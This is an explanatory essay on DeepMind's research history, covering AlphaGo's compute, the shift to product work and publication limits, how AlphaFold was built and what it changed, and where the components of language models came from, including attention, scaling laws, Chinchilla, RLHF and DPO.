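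Compute mattered much more for AlphaGo than for the Atari player. On 50 graphics cards, training the policy network on human games took about three weeks, improving it through self-play took a day, and training the value network took a week, for a total of about 1,450 card-days. The same work would have taken almost two years on the two cards Krizhevsky had in his bedroom, not counting failed runs or the 30 million extra games. Playing needed less compute than training. A version on one machine with eight graphics cards won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, though a version with 176 cards beat it 77% of the time.

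DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code, but its papers contained enough detail for others to build similar programs. A group at Facebook rebuilt a later version, AlphaZero, with about 2,000 graphics cards, and a volunteer project rebuilt another with donated computing time.

### The turn towards products

DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to separate the laboratory from Google. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Fortune, 2026). In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, where Dean and Hinton had worked.

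The company's description of itself changed at once. In its accounts for 2022, its mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, the mission is to build AI responsibly and "improve billions of people's lives". Its stated main activity changed from research and application of machine learning to "AI systems development". In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

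In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that managers considered "strategic" now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

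Researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing badly, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

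Much of this fits the model of Aghion and his co-authors, in which a company's scientists lose freedom as a project nears the market. DeepMind's researchers kept their freedom while general-purpose AI seemed distant, and lost much of it within months of a competitor's success.

### The AlphaFold team

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, was the greatest success of the older approach. Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, over the previous year the company had moved most of the original authors to other work, including Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had gone to Isomorphic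 Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, confirmed the change of strategy. For nine years each project had pursued one major scientific challenge. DeepMind now emphasizes systems built on Gemini that help scientists with their work and eventually automate parts of it. His statement appears in a Chinese account of the *Financial Times* report, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). Earlier in the year Jumper had moved to a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in computer programming.

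Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. The *Financial Times* found that almost a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, while Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers' careers, counted 13 of 29. The two may have included different authors, or treated a move to Isomorphic Labs differently.

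The importance of the break-up is easy to overstate. DeepMind told *Scientific American* that many of the moves were more than a year old, and the public database and prediction server are still running. Moult was not surprised by the decision, since the team had achieved its goal. Randolph adds that researchers elsewhere have already reproduced and extended much of the work. Important questions remain, such as how proteins change shape as they function, and universities can pursue some of them without DeepMind.

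In August 2026, Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu, became its chairman and took the post of chief scientist at Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu told staff that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the plans for Gemini, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). On the same day, Jeff Dean left with three colleagues to found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Alphabet as an investor. Dean said that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

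### Extra science, or scientists taken from universities?

AlphaGo is fairly good evidence for the view that DeepMind did basic science that universities could not fund. Universities had the ideas and some of the people, but no public funder was offering a team of 20 the salaries and machines to spend two years on a board game. Governments could have funded such work, since they pay far more for telescopes and particle accelerators. Google was willing to take the risk first, and it accepted at least £1.2 billion of DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 alone.

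Critics argue that DeepMind took talent and topics away from universities. The Atari player fits this view better, because it took little computing power to train and the researchers who built it had learned their skills at universities in several countries. If they had stayed in academic jobs, they might have produced something similar and trained more students. But nobody at a university had managed it in the eight years after Riedmiller's work, which suggests that these researchers would not have done it without being brought together.

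It is hard to tell from DeepMind's hiring how much universities lost. Zeki found that, among ten AI companies, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. This does not show how many recruits would otherwise have chosen a university. Many would probably have joined another company, perhaps in California.

DeepMind gave little money directly to universities. Its academic donations and sponsorships reached £14.4 million in 2023, about 1% of its expenses, and fell to £3.9 million in 2024. It contributed mainly by publishing its research. Sifted cites an estimate that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Stanford or Berkeley.

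That repayment is now less certain, which makes the criticism stronger than it was in 2016. Scientists who left universities to do open-ended research have ended up working on a commercial product, and most of those who leave DeepMind do not seem to be returning to universities. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

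Google has a good reason to keep some results to itself. It published the transformer, and OpenAI used the design to build the product that threatened Google's main business. This is the problem Arrow described. A company that can keep its results private for six months may be willing to pay for more research, including work that it later publishes.

Other researchers lose time and money repeating experiments that DeepMind has already done, including the failed ones. Six months is a long delay when laboratories release new models several times a year. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, on how to divide compute between a model's size and its training data, and competitors could use the result immediately. A similar paper would probably face the embargo today. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the new rules would stifle innovation, although companies like Iris.ai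 benefit from free research.

Holding back unfavourable results is harder to defend, because it protects Google's reputation more than its inventions. A paper showing that Gemini performs badly at some task would give competitors few methods to copy, but it would help customers and outside researchers decide how far to trust the model.

Strict publication rules probably also make it harder for DeepMind to keep researchers. Stern's findings on biologists' job offers suggest that a laboratory that restricts publication has to pay more or lose people. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Rivals were also offering large sums and shares in companies that had not yet gone public,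 so the rules probably explain only part of it. Researchers who move say they care about computing power and the freedom to choose their technical approach as well as money, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

Departures also weaken the secrecy, because researchers take much of what they know with them even when an embargo delays their papers. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. Competitors with enough money can hire the people who did the work, while most university groups have to wait for the paper.

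## AlphaFold: public data, a private solution and university rebuilding

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes from the order of the amino acids, often about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Public funders had paid for most of the data, and university researchers had set up the test of prediction accuracy and found the most useful clue for predicting the shapes.

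Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA. But finding its shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Fewer than one in a thousand known proteins have an experimental structure. A computer can't find the shape by trying every possibility, because there are too many. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal worked out that a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them per second would take about 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

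### Public data and a blind test

Since 1971, structural biologists have deposited the protein shapes they find in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Since the 1990s, they have had to do so before publishing a paper about a structure. The rule avoids part of the problem Arrow described, because scientists receive credit for the paper while everyone else receives the data. When DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. At $100,000 each, those structures would have cost about $10 billion, roughly six times what DeepMind lost from 2017 to 2019.

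In the early 1990s several groups reported good predictions, but some already knew the shapes of the proteins they were predicting. John Moult and others therefore started a blind contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

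The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 100, the score is about 79. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score around 20 is close to random and one around 50 means the overall fold is right. CASP's assessors treat a prediction that scores 90 as roughly as accurate as an experiment.

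The most useful clue came from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even when their sequences differ a lot. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch. If a mutation puts a larger one at position 12, the protein may work well only if a smaller one appears at position 80. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Researchers look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one related protein's sequence in each row and matching positions in the same column.

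For many years this worked badly, because positions can also change together without touching. If position 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 150, then 12 and 150 will vary together too. From about 2010, academic groups separated direct from indirect links by analysing all the pairs at once. The best predictions of which positions touch had been right only about 20% of the time. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that they reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The rise to 70% came from deep neural networks that treated the grid of pairs as an image. Jinbo Xu's academic group had developed the first major version.

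### DeepMind's first entry

DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with about ten researchers. The first AlphaFold predicted how likely each possible distance was between each pair of positions in the chain. It turned these probabilities into a kind of energy that was lowest when the chain matched the predicted distances, then adjusted the chain in small steps to reduce that energy. Xu had also begun predicting distances, apparently independently, but used only the most likely distance for each pair.

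AlphaFold won the contest, although it had the best model for only about a third of the proteins. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that the field had made almost twice its usual progress since the previous contest. He also thought that combining Xu's predicted distances with the folding software from Yang Zhang's university group might have rivalled AlphaFold. Nobody combined them because the groups were competing and kept their work secret until the results came out.

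This complicates Nelson's argument that university researchers have stronger motives to share. They did publish, but the contest encouraged them to wait up to two years before doing so, while DeepMind's team could exchange ideas every day. AlQuraishi also pointed out that university groups had almost no well-paid software engineers.

He criticised drug companies even more harshly. They had far more to gain from protein structures than Google did, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. Yet they had spent almost nothing on prediction methods and had concentrated on particular drug projects. AlphaFold therefore depended on both private money and an owner willing to let researchers work on a general problem for years.

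### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind completely redesigned the system for the 2020 contest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that takes in sequences and outputs atomic positions.

AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for sequences related to the target protein and aligns them. It can also use known structures of similar proteins, but does not depend on them. Its accuracy does depend on the number of related sequences, dropping substantially below about 30 and improving little above 100.

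A module called the Evoformer then passes two tables through 48 blocks, each of which updates both tables. One table represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. Each entry is a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The Evoformer relies heavily on attention, a technique from language models that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weigh most.

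Each block passes evidence from the alignment to the pair table. For positions i and j, it multiplies the numbers for i by the numbers for j in each sequence s, and adds up the results:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₛ aₛᵢ ⊗ bₛⱼ

Here z is the entry in the pair table, a and b are lists of numbers computed from the alignment, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Positions that change together leave a pattern in this sum. Earlier methods reduced the alignment to such statistics once, at the start. AlphaFold 2 returns to the alignment repeatedly, using the current pair table to select which positions to compare next.

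The block also makes the pairs consistent with each other. If positions 5 and 40 are 4 ångströms apart, and 40 and 90 are 6 apart, then 5 and 90 cannot be more than 10 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair. This design makes the rule about distances easier for the network to learn, though nobody programs the rule in.

The structure module converts the tables into a shape. It represents each amino acid's backbone as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module shifts and rotates them into place over several rounds. At first it ignores the fact that the amino acids form a chain, so it can improve every part of the protein at once without keeping the ends joined. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

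AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back through the network with the same weights, which the team calls recycling. Four passes through the 48 blocks give 192 intermediate structures. The network found the right shape for some proteins within the first few layers, but it kept rearranging the structure of a difficult coronavirus protein almost to the end.

Because the whole system is one network, backpropagation can adjust every part of it to improve the final shape. AlQuraishi and another group had already built networks of this kind, though theirs were much less accurate. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank. It then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures.

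Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, or about 1,400 core-days. AlphaGo had needed a similar number of card-days, on different hardware. A large university computing centre could have managed one such run, but it would have been harder for a university to pay for the many designs that did not work and for a team of engineers to test them quickly. When the DeepMind team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy.

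### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. The table compares DeepMind's results with those of the next best entry. A z-score measures how far a prediction lies above the average of all teams, and the contest adds up each team's z-scores over the targets. The TM-score is another measure of overall similarity, with a maximum of 1.

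| Contest and measure | DeepMind | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, summed z-scores, hardest targets | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2020, summed z-scores | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| 2020, average TM-score, all targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 2020, average TM-score, hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 2020, median backbone error (ångströms) | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The 2018 figures come from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, and the 2020 figures from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, *Protein Structure Prediction* and Jumper and colleagues. Zhang's group came second in 2018, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington in 2020. The summed z-scores from the two years cover different sets of targets, but DeepMind's lead clearly grew. Its total was 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020.

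The scores were so high that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues checked with a membrane protein whose structure no one could have known, since they had spent almost ten years failing to work it out from their own X-ray data. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

They concluded that DeepMind had solved the basic problem for most single proteins, as long as the program can use the sequence and structure databases. AlphaFold 2 did not show how a protein folds, how it moves, or how its shape changes when it interacts with other molecules.

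### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

DeepMind at first said little about how AlphaFold 2 worked. AlQuraishi complained that its talk at the contest "barely resembled a methods talk". Baker's group used DeepMind's outline to build a similar network, RoseTTAFold, which nearly matched AlphaFold 2. The group published it in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results, and DeepMind published its full method and code the same month.

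University researchers quickly combined RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold. *Where to From Here?* reports that Baker's laboratory and Qian Cong's used both to examine 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and found 106 previously unidentified assemblies.

DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 2, but not the code for training it. In 2022 AlQuraishi's group, by then at Columbia University, and its collaborators released OpenFold, an independently rebuilt version of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain and modify.

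DeepMind also made its predictions free to use, in a database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), part of a publicly funded laboratory. The first release, in July 2021, had 365,000 predicted structures and covered almost every human protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had until then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. By July 2022 the database had more than 200 million structures.

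*Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports that in the next contest, in 2022, more than 60 groups made large gains in predicting how proteins fit together, mostly by using AlphaFold 2 or similar software. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to both private and university researchers. Hassabis and Jumper shared one half, and Baker received the other for designing new proteins.

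### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use it only through a website, which limited the number of predictions and did not let them test potential drugs.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to the trade magazine GEN. They complained that they could not test the paper's claims or build on them. The paper described the method step by step, but the signers expected that turning the description into working software would take months. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes their disappointment at "the lack of code, or even executables".

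DeepMind defended the website as a balance between researchers' access and its own commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. *Nature*'s editor appeared to suggest that biosecurity was another reason, but DeepMind had never said so, according to an article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

The commercial reason is easier to accept for the software than for the paper. A paper in *Nature* brings scientific credit, and in return other researchers normally get the means to check the work.

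Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only, so drug companies still could not use the model. Academics had to apply for the trained weights and wait two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024).

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filled that gap by releasing Boltz-1 a few days after DeepMind's code came out, and they let companies use it too. The Boltz models matched AlphaFold 3 on key tasks and were downloaded more than five million times, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026), a business newsletter. The developers then founded a company and made the same commercial choice as DeepMind by not giving away their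 newer models. The company began selling these models in 2026 and announced $110 million of investment that November.

Other groups continue to publish open models. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) reports that the OpenFold team released OpenFold3 in October 2025. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released ESMFold2 in May 2026. ESMFold2 builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that its accompanying atlas covers far more proteins than AlphaFold's database. The company Aureka (2026) released an open model for drug discovery in July.

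Universities can now do slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, though they use DeepMind's own software to do it. The highest-scoring entry in the 2024 contest came from Jianyi Yang's university group in China, which used AlphaFold and put extra work into the alignments. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found that most predictions for single proteins were as accurate as experiments could confirm. But on proteins bound to drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every team that took part.

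Predictions for RNA were still poor. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank has far fewer RNA structures to learn from. More experimental data may therefore matter as much as better networks. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the British consortium OpenBind released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, along with a fully open model.

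### How many years did DeepMind save?

AlphaFold 2 probably arrived four to eight years before universities would have matched its accuracy. The best predictions for the hardest proteins scored about 40 in 2016. By 2020 the best groups apart from DeepMind scored just under 60, a gain of about five points a year. At that rate, those groups would have reached 80 in 2024 and 90 in 2026. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi was more pessimistic and did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

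A forecast that relies on a straight line through two points is weak. Scores had barely moved between 2002 and 2016, so progress could easily have stalled again. By 2020 university groups had also learned from the first AlphaFold, which makes their independent progress look faster than it was. But deep learning was improving quickly everywhere, and other companies had become interested. In 2020 the Chinese company Tencent ran a public prediction server, and 11 other groups submitted its answer for Lupas's membrane protein as their own best prediction.

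DeepMind probably saved more than the eight months that RoseTTAFold's speed might suggest, because Baker's group started with an outline of the solution and, more importantly, with proof that one existed. As AlQuraishi put it, much of what remained was engineering rather than science.

Universities' quick rebuilding of AlphaFold 2 shows that they had the skills and computers to use the idea once they knew it. If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold 2 secret, biologists outside Google would have lost most of the years it saved them.

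AlphaFold 3 probably saved less time. Two months earlier, Baker's group had published RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which modelled many of the same combinations of molecules less accurately. Boltz-1 followed AlphaFold 3 by only six months, although it too drew on DeepMind's published method.

### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein looked for changes in laboratory biology after July 2021. They found that biologists continued to solve structures experimentally at almost the same rate, although they had expected that free predictions might replace experiments. They also found little sign that experimenters had moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but they cite a 2026 study by Qian that did find a shift away from well-predicted proteins.

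Biologists used the predictions to help with experiments. X-ray data alone do not give a structure, so researchers often start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins with no similar experimental structure, the share of projects using a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures for these proteins relied on starting shapes derived from AlphaFold.

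To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein used a curated list of about 570,000 proteins. Only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so AlphaFold added far more information about the other 92%. After its release, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the rest. This is fairly strong evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study. It does not show that they did more research in total, since some may have switched proteins.

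Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a much larger effect on experiments. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a comparison group's, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept full control of the method and the report.

Both results can be true, because one concerns AlphaFold's users and the other concerns the whole field. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that very productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by their earlier records to reduce this bias, but matching cannot remove it entirely. The flat total is better evidence that AlphaFold has not yet led to many more experimental structures.

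Drug research has changed less, at least in public data. Hill and Stein found no increase in early tests of small molecules on the proteins with newly predicted structures during the first three years, though their estimates were imprecise. Biologists may first need to learn what these proteins do in disease. Drug companies often keep such tests private, so the data could miss an increase in their laboratories.

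## Language models: where the parts were invented

One laboratory built AlphaFold, but no single group invented the language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. A language model predicts the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text (pre-training), then shape its behaviour and skills (post-training). Of twelve important ideas behind current models, five came from universities, six from companies and one from a mixed team. Companies produced the ideas that took many large training runs to find. Universities mostly produced ideas they could test on a few chips, although Google also tested the Transformer, the most famous of these ideas, on only eight chips.

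### Attention and the Transformer

Modern language models grew out of machine translation. In 2014 the newest systems used one neural network to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers, and a second network to write the translation from that list. The list had a fixed length, so translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, solved this problem with attention. They kept a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for each word j of the original sentence. Before writing word i of the translation, their system took a weighted average of these lists:

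cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Here eᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant word j of the original is to word i of the translation. The exponentials turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. To translate "the man" into French, for example, the system has to choose "le", "la", "les" or "l'" based on the noun. If "the" scores 2 and "man" scores 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so both words influence the choice.

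Attention raised the score for translating English into French from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale up to 100. Longer training raised it to 28.5, still well below the 33.3 of an older kind of system. The gap was mainly due to the network's vocabulary, which was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the older system.

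A year later, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) at the University of Edinburgh dealt with the unknown words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* by splitting rare words into common fragments, now called tokens. They adapted a compression method from 1994 that starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Suppose a text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" appear side by side nine times, so they merge into "es", which then merges with "t" to form "est". A few steps later the vocabulary also contains "low", and the system can write "lowest", a word it has never seen, as "low" plus "est". The Edinburgh group ran its experiments with code that the Montreal researchers had made public.

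These networks still read text one word at a time, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the word-by-word reading and relied on attention alone to connect the words. In their Transformer, each token has a query, which describes the information it needs, a key, which describes the information it can supply, and a value, which contains that information. The network learns how to compute all three. It then calculates:

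Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the number of entries in each query, and softmax turns scores into weights as before. For example, suppose d is 4 and the sentence is "the dog was tired, so it slept". To keep the example short, we use only three of the words before "it". The query for "it" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the keys are (2, 2, 0, 1) for "dog", (0, 0, 1, 2) for "was" and (1, 0, 2, 0) for "tired". Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives 6, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The network therefore updates "it" mostly with information from "dog".

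Without the division, long queries would produce very large scores. Nearly all the weight would then fall on one token, and backpropagation would barely change the network.

The Transformer also depends on residual connections, which He, Zhang and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). A layer with such a connection adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so it only has to learn a correction. This let the team train networks with up to 152 layers and win the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

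The larger Transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics cards, or 28 card-days, compared with about 1,450 for AlphaGo. Many university groups could have afforded to train the Transformer but, as with DeepMind's Atari player, few could have kept so many researchers on one project.

### How to divide compute between model and text

In 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI pre-trained a Transformer to predict the next token in ordinary text, then adapted it to other tasks. They called the first step generative pre-training, the "GP" in GPT. Because pre-training needs no labelled examples, developers could use almost any text they could collect, and computing power became a main limit.

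In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much language models improve with more compute. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. With enough data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. A company could use such curves to forecast the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. Jared Kaplan worked at both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and the nine other authors worked at OpenAI.

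Kaplan and his co-authors advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that this advice was wrong (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Training normally adjusts a model in steps that shrink on a schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run scheduled to end there. This biased the comparison towards larger models.

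The DeepMind team described the loss with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The next term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on too little text. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. At the best split, a small shift towards a larger model would gain exactly as much from the extra parameters as it lost from the missing text, which happens when:

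αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

The team found α and β to be similar, so N and D should each grow roughly with the square root of the compute. Two other ways of estimating the split gave nearly the same answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives C = 120N². A budget of 1.2 × 10²² operations therefore suits a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. With 100 times the budget, both numbers should be ten times larger.

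To test the rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which wastes some training compute but saves money every time someone uses the model.

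Only a rich laboratory could have run the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that they took about 10²³ operations, some 2,600 times as many as the experiments in the Transformer paper. Checking the result took far less computation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and showed that DeepMind's paper had understated the uncertainty in its formula. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a Stanford-led group found that the rule held up even though the original paper was ambiguous about how it counted parameters.

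### Learning from preferences without a reward model

A pre-trained model continues a text plausibly, but the continuation may not be a helpful answer. Developers close much of this gap by training the model on people's preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern version of this method at OpenAI and DeepMind, using Atari games and simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the game player or robot to earn a high predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. The team acknowledged that earlier researchers had used the same basic approach on much simpler tasks, and described its contribution as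 scaling it up.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For a university, the reinforcement learning stage was expensive and hard to run reliably. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers use the reward model to train both the language model and a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. They also need a fourth large network, a frozen copy of the original language model, to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. The language model must also keep generating new answers during training, which is slow.

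A Stanford group showed that the reward model was unnecessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal, which is to earn a high reward, r, while staying close to the original model, π₀. Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution to this problem. The best model, π, gives answer y to prompt x with probability:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

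The number β sets how strongly the method penalises drift. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice, so nobody could use the formula directly. The Stanford group solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The standard model of preferences, which resembles the rating system in chess, holds that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels:

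P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)])

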